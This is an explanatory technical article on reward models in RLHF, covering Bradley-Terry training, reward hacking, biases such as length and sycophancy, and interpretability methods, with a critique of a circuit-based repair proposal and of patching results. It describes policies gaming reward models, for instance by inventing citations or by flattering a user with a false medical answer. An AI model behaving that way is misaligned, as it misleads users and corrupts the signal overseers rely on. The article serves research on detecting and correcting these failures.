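# Using mechanistic interpretability to diagnose and correct reward-model failures

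## Reward models, how they fail, and the tools for looking inside them

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. AI developers learn this score from human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to human comparisons, and finally adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score well.

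Any error in a reward model's score becomes part of what the policy learns. Researchers can use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, to look for the source of such errors in the reward model and perhaps correct them there. The field has mostly studied models that write text. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, calls mechanistic evaluation of them "almost non-existent".

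### From language model to scorer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, the hidden state. An ordinary language model turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers usually replace that output with a small linear layer that turns the hidden state of the last token into a single score, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. In symbols:

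r = w_r · h + b

Here h is the final hidden state, w_r is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". This layer is called the reward head. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely studied open reward model, h has 4,096 entries, and the rest of the eight-billion-parameter network affects the score only through them.

The training data are comparisons: a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. To turn comparisons into scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as e^r, that probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises, on average over the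 dataset,

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

In a hypothetical pair, the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability for the human choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is about twice as large for the swapped pair.

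Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss, so a reward score has no natural zero, and a score of 3 means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The constant b also cancels, leaving w_r · (h_c − h_r). The loss therefore depends on the two answers only through the difference between their hidden states along w_r.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training. A developer draws N answers from a language model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, so only the order of the scores matters.

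Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) sample answers, score them, and raise the probability of the ones that did well. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally the policy as it stood before this stage:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

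D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference would rarely give. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

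This objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Suppose the reference finds the two answers from the example equally likely. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy favours the one scoring 1.2 by about 5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are nearly 3,000 to 1. The size of a score gap thus strongly affects the policy that reinforcement learning produces, though it doesn't change which answer best-of-N keeps. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still train different policies. Anyone who edits a reward model and then checks only its ranking accuracy can miss a change in the policy it would train.

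Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward and obtained

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute in practice. It depends only on the prompt, though, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry loss then contains nothing but the policy and the reference:

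L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

The quantity β log( π / π_ref ) is the implicit reward. If a policy gives the chosen answer twice the probability that the reference does, and the rejected answer half, then at β = 0.1 its preference margin is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) ≈ 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% probability of preferring the chosen answer. A DPO policy has no reward head, so there is no w_r to inspect, but it learns from the same comparisons and can pick up the same faults.

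### Reward hacking and the usual biases

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a higher reward score without giving better answers by the standard the score is meant to measure. It doesn't require intent, because optimisation reinforces any feature of an answer that raises the score, including some that have little to do with quality.

The same few cues recur in reward-model failures. The best known is length, where the score changes with the number of words even when the content is equally correct. Bullet points, headings and bold type affect the score in a similar way. Another cue is sycophancy, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes as a tendency to go along with the user instead of giving reliable or truthful answers. A confident answer can score higher than a hedged one, even when the confident answer is wrong. The position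 of an answer option can also change its score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) add a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models.

A bias can also run in the unexpected direction. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the old preference.

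A reward model's biases can outweigh correctness, as in this invented example. A user asks whether antibiotics will clear up a cold and adds that they are fairly sure the answer is yes. One response reads: "No. Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics work only on bacteria." The other agrees with the user and continues for three confident paragraphs about finishing the full course. Suppose the reward model in effect gives 1.0 for correctness, 0.6 for agreeing with the user, and 0.5 for length and confidence. The false answer scores 1.1 and the true one 1.0, so best-of-2 selects the false one. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy makes the false answer about 2.7 times as likely as the true one.

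### Why more comparisons do not settle the matter

More preference data won't necessarily teach the model to ignore such cues. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, a network that measures quality and one that counts words can fit the data equally well, and more pairs of the same sort won't distinguish between them. Real data are messier, but Lamparth and colleagues argue that the problem remains. They say that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons whatever the sample size, and that a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one.

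*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quantifies length bias in a simulation where a hidden variable, user engagement, drives both the quality of a response and its length, but length itself has no effect on preference. An ordinary regression of preference on estimated quality and length still gives length a weight of about 0.53, so padding a response without changing its content raises its reward by about 0.53 times the added length. A causal method that first removes whatever length predicts brings the weight back to roughly zero. This is encouraging, but length was irrelevant in the simulation by design. With real annotators, nobody knows beforehand whether length is irrelevant, and a longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more.

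Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious when changing it, with the other features held fixed, does not change the expected true reward. Checking this requires the true reward, which comparisons do not supply. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on which answers one examines. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and answers used to test a reward model, and the policy distribution is what a policy writes after it has been optimised against that model. Length may track quality fairly well in the audit set but stop doing so once a policy has learned to pad its answers.

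Looking inside the network can show whether it represents length at all and whether changing that representation changes the score. A person still has to judge whether the score should depend on length.

### The inspection tools

Nearly all language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. The value of the residual stream at a given layer and token is the hidden state there. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive structure as central because it lets researchers break a computation into contributions from single components.

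A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which some property, such as length or agreement, varies. The dot product of a hidden state with the direction roughly measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis that properties correspond to directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which a concept takes a curved or otherwise nonlinear form.

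The cheapest way to find a direction is the difference of means:

d = mean( h with the property ) − mean( h without it )

The choice of examples largely determines which direction a researcher finds. For length, Fein and colleagues paired correct solutions to school maths problems with wordier versions, keeping the question and the correctness fixed while the wordiness changed. A researcher can then add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, which is known as steering, or subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along it.

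A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states; a single direction can serve as one. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that later layers use it, since a network can carry information that never affects its output. A powerful enough probe may also succeed by exploiting noise, so careful studies compare it with a control probe trained on random labels.

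Probes and differences of means only find properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without such a list. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, the features. In the version that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use, the steps are

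z = TopK( W_enc (h − b_pre) ) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder W_enc computes an activation for every feature, TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder W_dec uses the result to reconstruct the hidden state h as ĥ. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the paper's settings give a dictionary of 65,536 features with at most 192 active at once. A person or another language model then names each feature by reading the texts that activate it. The name is a guess until someone tests it. SAEs trained from different random starts can also yield different features.

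Attribution splits a score into the amounts that each component or feature adds to it. Reward models are unusually well suited to this because their head is linear and they output a single number, whereas a text-generating model scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

To measure a component's effect with activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the component's activation with its activation from another input, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records how far the output moves. Nadaf notes that preference pairs already supply the two inputs. If the chosen answer scores 1.2, and swapping in one attention module's output from the rejected answer lowers the score to 0.7, the module's effect on this pair is 0.5. Attribution can give a different figure for the same module, because later layers respond to the patch and may compensate for it.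 An unchanged score does not prove that the component was inactive, since other components may do the same job.

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together carry out an identifiable part of the model's computation. In the standard example, a model that has read "A B C A B" predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, and a later head uses that information to find what followed the earlier B. Researchers test a proposed circuit by checking whether removing it damages the behaviour and whether the circuit alone can reproduce it. Small circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

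### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

Researchers disagree about how much of this work counts as "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses of the word, two of which describe research communities more than methods. The other two are technical. The narrow one requires a causal account of how a network gets from input to output through its intermediate representations, and the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a stricter definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which an explanation must trace a "step by step continuous causal chain" from cause to phenomenon.

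Most work on reward models applies a lower standard for what counts as mechanistic. Fein and colleagues use the term "mechanistic reward shaping" for removing a direction from the hidden state and measuring the change in reward, and they don't claim a circuit-level explanation. They cite Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow sense of "mechanistic", which is a little generous because the edit is causal but doesn't show how the network computes the bias. Barez and colleagues would accept a successful edit of this kind as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as a mechanistic explanation, since it may disturb several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

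"Mechanistic" can refer to a circuit-level explanation or, more loosely, to any internal edit with a measured causal effect. Most results on reward models so far are edits of the looser kind, built on directions and SAE features. Such an edit can correct the scores on every tested answer even if no one knows why it works or which inputs would make it fail.

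## The proposal to let circuits guide augmentation, regularisation and ensembling

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (CART; Liu, 2025) proposes repairing reward models circuit by circuit. The method would find the circuits that handle rare inputs, estimate how easily a policy could exploit each one, and use the estimates to choose training examples, penalties and ensemble members. The September 2025 position paper gives a formula for almost every step but reports no experiments, so the only support for CART so far is the paper's reasoning and some earlier findings about language models.

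### Reward hacking as a failure on rare inputs

Liu argues that reward hacking is fundamentally a failure to generalise to the long tail, the many kinds of input that each appear only a few times in the training data. On this view, a reward model uses different circuits for different kinds of preference. The circuits for rare kinds get little training signal, so their contributions to the score are overconfident and inconsistent, and a policy learns to exploit them. Liu criticises existing defences, such as KL penalties and ensembles, for treating the reward model as a black box and addressing only the symptoms.

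Suppose 50 of 10,000 training comparisons concern maritime law, and in nearly all of the 50 the better answer happens to cite a court case. A circuit that rewards citations fits those pairs well, and nothing in the other 9,950 corrects it. A policy can then raise its score on maritime law questions by inventing citations.

This hypothesis is plausible for some failures but less convincing as an explanation of reward hacking in general. Fein and colleagues found length, sycophancy and overconfidence biases in five strong reward models, and long or flattering answers are not rare. A policy also doesn't choose its prompts, so it can write unusual answers but can't steer users towards an unusual topic such as maritime law. The hypothesis therefore makes most sense for rare kinds of answer. It may then explain some length bias too, since long answers are common but a 2,000-word reply to a yes-or-no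 question is rare. Liu's notation uses x for the input, so it doesn't specify whether the prompt or the answer is rare.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also blame a tail, but they mean the top of the reward scale. Their theoretical analysis traces over-optimisation to a reward model's inability to tell excellent answers from merely great ones. Such answers are scarce in the base model's output. A developer who accepts their diagnosis would collect better answers to ordinary questions, which is a different task from finding unusual inputs.

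### Rare-token neurons in language models

Liu expects reward models to contain rare-input circuits because language models seem to contain something similar for rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, sampled 25,088 tokens of web text and kept only correctly spelled English words from the rarer half of the vocabulary. For each neuron in the last MLP layer (one entry in the layer's internal activation vector), they fixed the activation at its average and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed.

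In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, 1.7% of the neurons formed a "plateau", meaning they had more influence than the trend among lower-ranked neurons would predict. Another 87.4% had almost no influence. The plateau emerged gradually during training. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), a follow-up on larger models, used a stricter definition of rare tokens and found a plateau of about 1% of neurons. It found no plateau for common tokens, and this difference is the most important finding for CART.

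*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) provides some independent support. It describes last-layer neurons that push a model's predictions towards or away from plain token frequencies. One of them makes the model less confident, apparently by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones.

The evidence that rare-token neurons work together as a circuit is weaker. *Emergent Specialization* reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 between their activations, against 0.03 for random neurons, but the pairwise correlations in its appendix range only from 0.004 to 0.052. Both figures could be right, because two neurons that are usually active have a high cosine similarity even if their activations don't vary together, but then 0.41 is poor evidence of coordination. In GPT-2 Large, the correlations among rare-token neurons are slightly lower than those among random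 neurons.

A more consistent result is that rare-token neurons, relative to their number, need fewer independent patterns than random neurons to account for 95% of the variation in their activations. Liu and colleagues found ratios of patterns to neurons of 0.72–0.81 for rare-token neurons and 0.82–0.90 for random ones. They left out the very rarest tokens because these behaved erratically from one analysis to the next. If rare preferences resemble rare tokens, this excluded part of the tail is where CART depends most on the result holding.

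None of this work shows that the specialised neurons are undertrained or error-prone. Researchers identified them by their influence on predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger specialisation helps explain why larger models handle rare tokens better.

### How far this carries over to reward models

All three language-model studies that Liu has led or written on this subject examine the last MLP layer, which is an awkward place to look in a reward model. The reward head reads only the final token, and no attention follows the last MLP layer to carry information there from earlier tokens. A last-layer neuron's activity on a rare word in the middle of an answer therefore can't affect the score.

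Leaving normalisation aside, a neuron's contribution to the reward at the final token is its activation times w_r · w_out, where w_out is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Language-model training shapes w_out to work with the vocabulary output, which the reward head replaces, so a neuron with a large effect on rare-token predictions may have almost no effect on the reward. Checking this product for known rare-token neurons would take very little computation. Specialised neurons in earlier layers could still matter, but the three studies don't test for them.

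Reward models' scores can correlate with token frequency. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports the scores that ten reward models gave to single-token answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More frequent words scored higher in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, in eight for the greatest and in seven for the worst. With the words' emotional tone held constant, the counts were two, five and eight respectively. The paper suggests that the effect leaks from the language model on which each reward model was built.

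Rare words therefore score too low on average, which would push a policy away from them. Liu's account holds only if some rare inputs score too high. A few may, since "sonder", a word coined in 2012, ranks near the top for one of the ten models. Policy training searches for the highest score, so a single overrated answer can matter more than a low average.

A component can specialise in reward without specialising in rare inputs. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) locates reward information in a small set of neurons inside language models, and their positions carry over between datasets. This suggests that different scenarios share circuits rather than each having its own. In reward models, Nadaf compared the ten components with the largest attributions for each of helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. On a scale where 1 means identical, the lists overlapped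 by 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, but only by 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, whose head scores 19 objectives separately. Whether different preferences use different components may therefore depend on the design of the head. However, Nadaf's components are whole attention and MLP modules, which could hide distinct groups of neurons, and he did not sort the preference pairs by rarity.

### The generalisation bound

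Liu treats the data as a mixture of common inputs (the head) and rare ones (the tail),

p(x) = α p_head(x) + (1 − α) p_tail(x)

and states that the error on rare inputs satisfies

L_tail ≤ L_head + C √( k log(1/δ) / N_tail ) + β Div

Here k is the number of circuits specialised for the tail, N_tail is the number of rare training examples, and C and β are constants (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Div measures how far the tail circuits diverge from the head circuits, but Liu doesn't define the measure or prove the bound. Similar bounds for models trained on one kind of data and applied to another normally include a term for how well any single model could do on both, but this one does not.

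Liu's formula is an upper bound, so it can't show that error on rare inputs increases with the number of specialised circuits, k, as Liu concludes. The bound can rise while the error stays the same. The value of k also depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between circuits, so counting two circuits as one lowers the bound without changing the network. The remaining advice, to collect more rare examples, doesn't require a circuit analysis.

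### Phase one: finding the circuits

CART first compares each neuron's average activation on rare and common inputs:

Δ_j = E_tail[ a_j(x) ] − E_head[ a_j(x) ]

Neurons with a large |Δ_j| become candidates. This doesn't quite match Liu's definition of a specialised circuit, which requires the average *absolute* activation to be higher on rare inputs by more than a threshold τ. A neuron that alternates between +2 and −2 on rare inputs and stays at zero on common ones fits the definition, but its Δ_j is zero. A neuron that stays at −3 on common inputs and at zero on rare ones has a Δ_j of 3 and becomes a candidate, even though it responds to the common inputs.

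Someone also has to decide which inputs are rare. Preference scenarios don't come with frequency counts as tokens do, and Liu gives no procedure for assigning them. If the rare set consists mostly of long legal questions, Δ_j will pick out neurons for length and law. Reward models may well have such neurons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) selects "bias-specific" neurons by how closely their activations track the amount of a spurious feature. Liu (2025) describes one remedy in *No Clustering, No Routing*, which is to pair each rare token with a common one of similar length, part of speech and position. CART would need the equivalent for whole answers.

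CART next groups the candidates into circuits. For each pair of neurons, it calculates mutual information (how much one activation reveals about the other) on rare inputs and subtracts the value on common inputs. Evidence from language models casts doubt on this step. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, rare-token neurons formed groups no tighter than random neurons did. *Distributed Specialization* also used mutual information and found higher clustering scores than for random neurons in all five models (0.27–0.39 against 0.15–0.19), but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an absence of clusters, though their test may have been too weak to confirm real clustering. In either case, CART has no clear set of groups to work on.

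Finally, CART uses activation patching to check that a candidate circuit affects the reward. This is sensible because attribution alone can misidentify causes, and it is practical for a short list of candidates. Nadaf needed about 30 minutes to patch all 64 modules on one pair, or roughly half a minute each. At that rate, testing one candidate on a thousand pairs takes about eight hours on a single GPU. But patching only shows that a circuit influences the score, so researchers must compare the result with human preferences to find out whether the influence is harmful.

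### Phase two: scoring vulnerability

CART rates each circuit c on three measures. Consistency looks at m rare inputs with similar meanings:

Consist(c) = 1 − (1/m) Σ |a_c(x_i) − ā_c| / max_j |a_c(x_j)|

where ā_c is the average activation. If four rewordings of an answer all produce an activation of 2, consistency is 1. If they produce 0, 0, 0 and 4, it is about 0.63. Sensitivity is the largest change in reward that a small nudge δ to the circuit's activation can cause, averaged over rare inputs:

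Sens(c) = E_tail[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | R(x; a_c + δ) − R(x; a_c) | ]

Coverage, Cov(c), is the share of rare inputs on which the circuit's activation exceeds a threshold. With three weights that the researcher chooses, the total is

Vuln(c) = α (1 − Consist(c)) + β Sens(c) + γ (1 − Cov(c))

For the first measure, Liu writes that "high consistency indicates exploitable uncertainty", but the formula assigns higher vulnerability to circuits with *low* consistency. Liu probably intended the formula, because it fits the claim that undertrained circuits behave erratically. The quoted sentence is still partly true, since a circuit that always rewards a court citation, real or invented, is perfectly consistent and very easy to exploit. Inconsistency isn't always a fault either, because "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" look alike but deserve very different scores.

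Sensitivity mostly measures importance. Liu writes the reward as a sum of circuit activations a_i(x), each multiplied by a weight w_i, plus a remainder. In this linear model, shifting a circuit's activation by ε changes the reward by |w_i| ε for any input, so every influential circuit counts as vulnerable. In a real network the change would vary with the input, but a policy can only write text, and perhaps no text produces the worst-case shift. Sensitivity is also in the reward model's own units, while the other two measures run from 0 to 1. Score gaps in Skywork are about a hundred times those in ArmoRM, so combining the three measures with the same weights would give very different rankings in the two models.

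The coverage term penalises circuits for specialising. If ten circuits each handle a different tenth of the rare inputs, together they handle all of them, but each has a coverage of 0.1 and looks vulnerable. A blind spot is an input that no circuit handles, so the useful measure is the share of rare inputs on which every circuit stays below the threshold.

None of the three measures uses human judgement. A direct test would be to remove a circuit's contribution and check whether the reward model then agrees with people more often on rare pairs.

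### Phase three: changing the training

The first intervention generates new examples. From a set of rewritten inputs, CART picks the one that most strongly activates the vulnerable circuits, then trains the reward model towards a target score y:

L_aug = average of ( R(x̃) − y )²

Preference data contain comparisons, not target scores, so the obvious fix is to generate pairs and apply the usual Bradley-Terry loss. People or another model would still have to label the new pairs, and a model's errors would carry over into its labels. A developer could instead rewrite both answers in an existing rare pair and keep the old label, provided the rewriting doesn't change which answer is better. Searching for inputs that activate a circuit also doesn't match the coverage measure, because it finds cases the circuit already responds to and leaves its blind spots unaddressed.

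The second intervention penalises variation in the vulnerable circuits:

L_circuit = λ Σ Var_tail[ a_c(x) ]

The penalty is lowest when a circuit has the same activation on every rare input. Such a circuit carries no information about those inputs, and its contribution cancels when the model compares two rare answers. The other losses discourage this, but they include few rare examples. The circuit would also have perfect consistency and, if its activation is above the threshold, full coverage. Penalising variance only among rewordings of the same answer would avoid the problem, and Liu's consistency measure already uses such groups.

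Third comes a curriculum, which multiplies each example's squared error by

w_t(x) = min( 1, η t · 1[x is rare] )

where t is the training step, η sets the pace, and the last factor is 1 for rare inputs and 0 for others. With η = 0.001, a rare example starts with a weight near zero and reaches full weight at step 1,000. Liu's reason is that too many rare examples early on might overwhelm the circuits. But the diagnosis was that these circuits receive too little training, and this schedule gives them less at first and never more than the ordinary weight afterwards.

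The proposal adds the three losses to the standard loss on common inputs. Training on the total will change the network, including the circuits found in the first phase. Training could lower the variance penalty by moving the same computation into unmeasured neurons, so a developer would have to repeat the search as training proceeds.

The last intervention combines K reward models whose circuits have complementary strengths:

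R_ensemble(x) = Σ α_k R^(k)(x), with Σ α_k = 1

CART chooses the weights α_k that minimise squared error on rare examples, which again requires target scores. Fitting the weights to comparisons would work better, once the models' scores are on a common scale. The formula does not include circuits, so they could matter only in the choice of models, and Liu gives no rule for judging whether two models' circuits complement each other.

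### What a test would have to show

As of December 2026, there seem to be no published tests of CART or searches for rare-input circuits in reward models. Liu acknowledges that circuit analysis is resource-intensive, that real circuits may overlap or shift, and that researchers lack good benchmarks for rare inputs.

A test would first have to show that reward models are less accurate on rare inputs than on common ones of equal difficulty. The cleanest way is to train two reward models from the same starting point, one on a full preference dataset and the other on the same dataset with 95% of the comparisons on one topic removed, and then test both on that topic. Because both models would see identical test inputs, differences in length or subject could not explain a gap in accuracy.

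If the second model did worse, the researcher could look for neurons that account for the gap. Patching them should change accuracy on the rare topic but have little effect on other topics, and the researcher should find the same neurons with a fresh sample of questions. The vulnerability score would then have to predict, before any policy training, which errors a policy later exploits. It should also predict them better than a measure that is easy to compute, such as the number of similar training examples. Nadaf proposes a similar experiment for a different index but has not run it.

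Each repair also needs a fair baseline. Generated examples should beat the same number of randomly chosen rare examples, the variance penalty should beat ordinary regularisation, and an ensemble built from circuit analysis should beat one of equal size built without it. People who never see the reward scores would have to judge the resulting policies.

Researchers can test each of CART's three routes without accepting its theory of rare inputs. They can check whether inspecting a model's internals yields better training data than spending the same labelling budget without doing so, whether a training penalty can stop a reward model from relying on a cue without destroying information it needs, and whether internal differences between reward models help in choosing which ones to combine in an ensemble.

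## Tracing a reward score to layers and components

To repair a reward model from the inside, a researcher first has to find the parts that produce the bad score. Most tools for this come from work on text-generating models and end by multiplying a hidden state by the unembedding, a large matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, for example, applies the unembedding at an early layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. A reward model has a single row of weights, w_r, instead of this matrix, so software that looks up results by token does not work on it. Nadaf therefore rebuilt the main tools around w_r in the reward-lens library, released in April 2026.

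A reward model's single score is easier to trace than a language model's scores for every token in its vocabulary. Preference pairs supply the two inputs needed for activation patching, but two real answers to a prompt usually differ in almost every word. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend inputs that differ in only one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

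### Splitting the score

Every attention module and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the hidden state at the last token is a sum:

h_final = h_embed + Σ ( attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ )

Here h_embed is the vector for the token itself, and ℓ runs over the layers. Taking the dot product of both sides with w_r and adding the constant b gives

r = w_r · h_embed + Σ ( w_r · attn_ℓ + w_r · mlp_ℓ ) + b

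Each term is one component's attribution. For a preference pair, the researcher subtracts the rejected answer's terms from the chosen answer's, and b cancels. If an MLP contributes 3.0 to the chosen answer and 1.2 to the rejected one, it accounts for 1.8 of the gap between the two scores.

The models Nadaf studied normalise the final hidden state before applying the head. Normalisation divides the whole vector by a measure of its size, so each component's share depends on the outputs of all the others. The split Nadaf calls exact is therefore exact only for a fixed divisor, and the two answers in a pair have different divisors. He treats the normalisation as part of w_r and accepts a small inconsistency.

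### Where in the network a preference appears

The reward lens stops the sum early and reads the hidden state after layer ℓ as if it were the last:

lens_ℓ = w_r · h_ℓ + b

For each pair, Nadaf recorded the first layer at which the gap between the two answers' readings reached half its final value, expressed as a fraction of the network's depth. He used 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity, all from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Both Skywork and ArmoRM have 32 layers, so a depth of 0.90 falls around layer 29.

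| Pairs | Skywork depth | Skywork final gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

Nadaf interprets the late, uniform depths in Skywork as evidence of one preference mechanism near the output, and the earlier, more scattered depths in ArmoRM as a result of its many objectives. Noise could also explain the ArmoRM depths, which rise in exactly the same order as the model's final gaps. When the final gap is tiny, a chance fluctuation in an early layer can easily reach half of it. The lens also measures ArmoRM along the average of its 19 objective directions, whereas the model weights the objectives differently for each prompt.

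Even in Skywork, the model may compute its preference earlier than a late reading suggests, because the lens only detects what a layer has written along w_r. Middle layers could compute which answer is better and store the result in another direction, and the last layers could then copy it onto w_r. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patched a 16-layer language model tuned on preferences and traced most of the effect to layer 8, halfway up. That study used a different kind of model and a small dataset, but it shows how much a causal measure and a lens reading could differ.

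### Attribution and patching disagree

Attribution mostly points to the last MLPs. Nadaf ranked the 64 attention and MLP modules by attribution for each pair and counted how often each module made the top ten. The final MLP, mlp_L31 (layers count from zero), made the top ten in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models. The MLPs just below it came next in Skywork. The results were more spread out in ArmoRM, where mlp_L12 came second for safety.

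Nadaf then compared these attributions with the effects of noising, a form of patching that runs the model on the chosen answer but replaces one module's activations with those from the rejected answer. Noising tests whether the module is necessary for the high score. Denoising does the reverse, inserting the module's activations from the chosen answer into a run on the rejected one, to test whether the module is enough to restore the score.

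A rank correlation of 1 would mean that attribution and patching ranked the modules identically. In Skywork, the correlation was −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety, with a mean of −0.256. In ArmoRM, it was −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075 respectively, with a mean of −0.027. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, mlp_L31 had the highest attribution (5.60), followed by mlp_L30 (1.90). The largest patching effects were at the opposite end of the network, in mlp_L0 (30.31) and mlp_L1 (11.53), while those of the late MLPs were near zero.

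### Two pathways for one preference

A small invented network shows how such a reversal can arise. Component E, in an early layer, detects that an answer is correct but writes this in a direction the reward head doesn't read. Component A reads E's output and adds 2.0 to the score. Component B also reads E's output, but adds 1.4 only if A fails. The chosen answer is correct and scores 2.0, and the rejected one scores 0.

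| Component | Attribution | Effect of patching it alone | Effect after A is patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| A | 2.0 | 0.6 | – |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Attribution ranks A first and gives E no credit, because E affects the score only through other components. Patching ranks E first and understates A's effect, because B compensates for 70% of the loss, about the share that Heimersheim and Nanda cite for backup components in a real language model. Denoising would have shown A's full effect of 2.0, because E is off and B adds nothing in a run on the rejected answer.

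B looks irrelevant under attribution and both kinds of single patch. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such components by removing the main components first and then ranking the others by how much their effects grow. The method recovered the known backup heads in a well-studied language-model circuit. In the invented network, the method would find B because B's effect rises from 0 to 1.4.

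### Other explanations for the disagreement

Nadaf similarly explains his results by saying that parallel paths compensate for a late MLP, while nothing downstream can replace an early layer. This can't account for mlp_L31, however, because no component comes after it to compensate, only the final normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites evidence that normalisation causes part of the self-repair in language models, but here it would have to cancel almost the whole effect. Replacing mlp_L31's output at the last token should change the score by roughly the block's attribution for the pair.

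The more likely cause is how the library handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, up to the end of the shorter text. Suppose the chosen text ends at token 300 and the rejected one at token 200. The patch overwrites tokens 1 to 200, but the reward head reads only token 300, so patching the last MLP has exactly zero effect, regardless of what that MLP computes. Patching an earlier module can still affect token 300 through the attention layers above it, and lower modules have more of these layers above them. The procedure could therefore lower late modules' patching ranks even without any redundancy.

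Another possibility is that the block contributed 5.60 to one answer's score and a similar amount to the other's, in which case swapping the two contributions would change little. A rerun on answers of equal length, with attributions computed as differences between the answers, would settle both questions.

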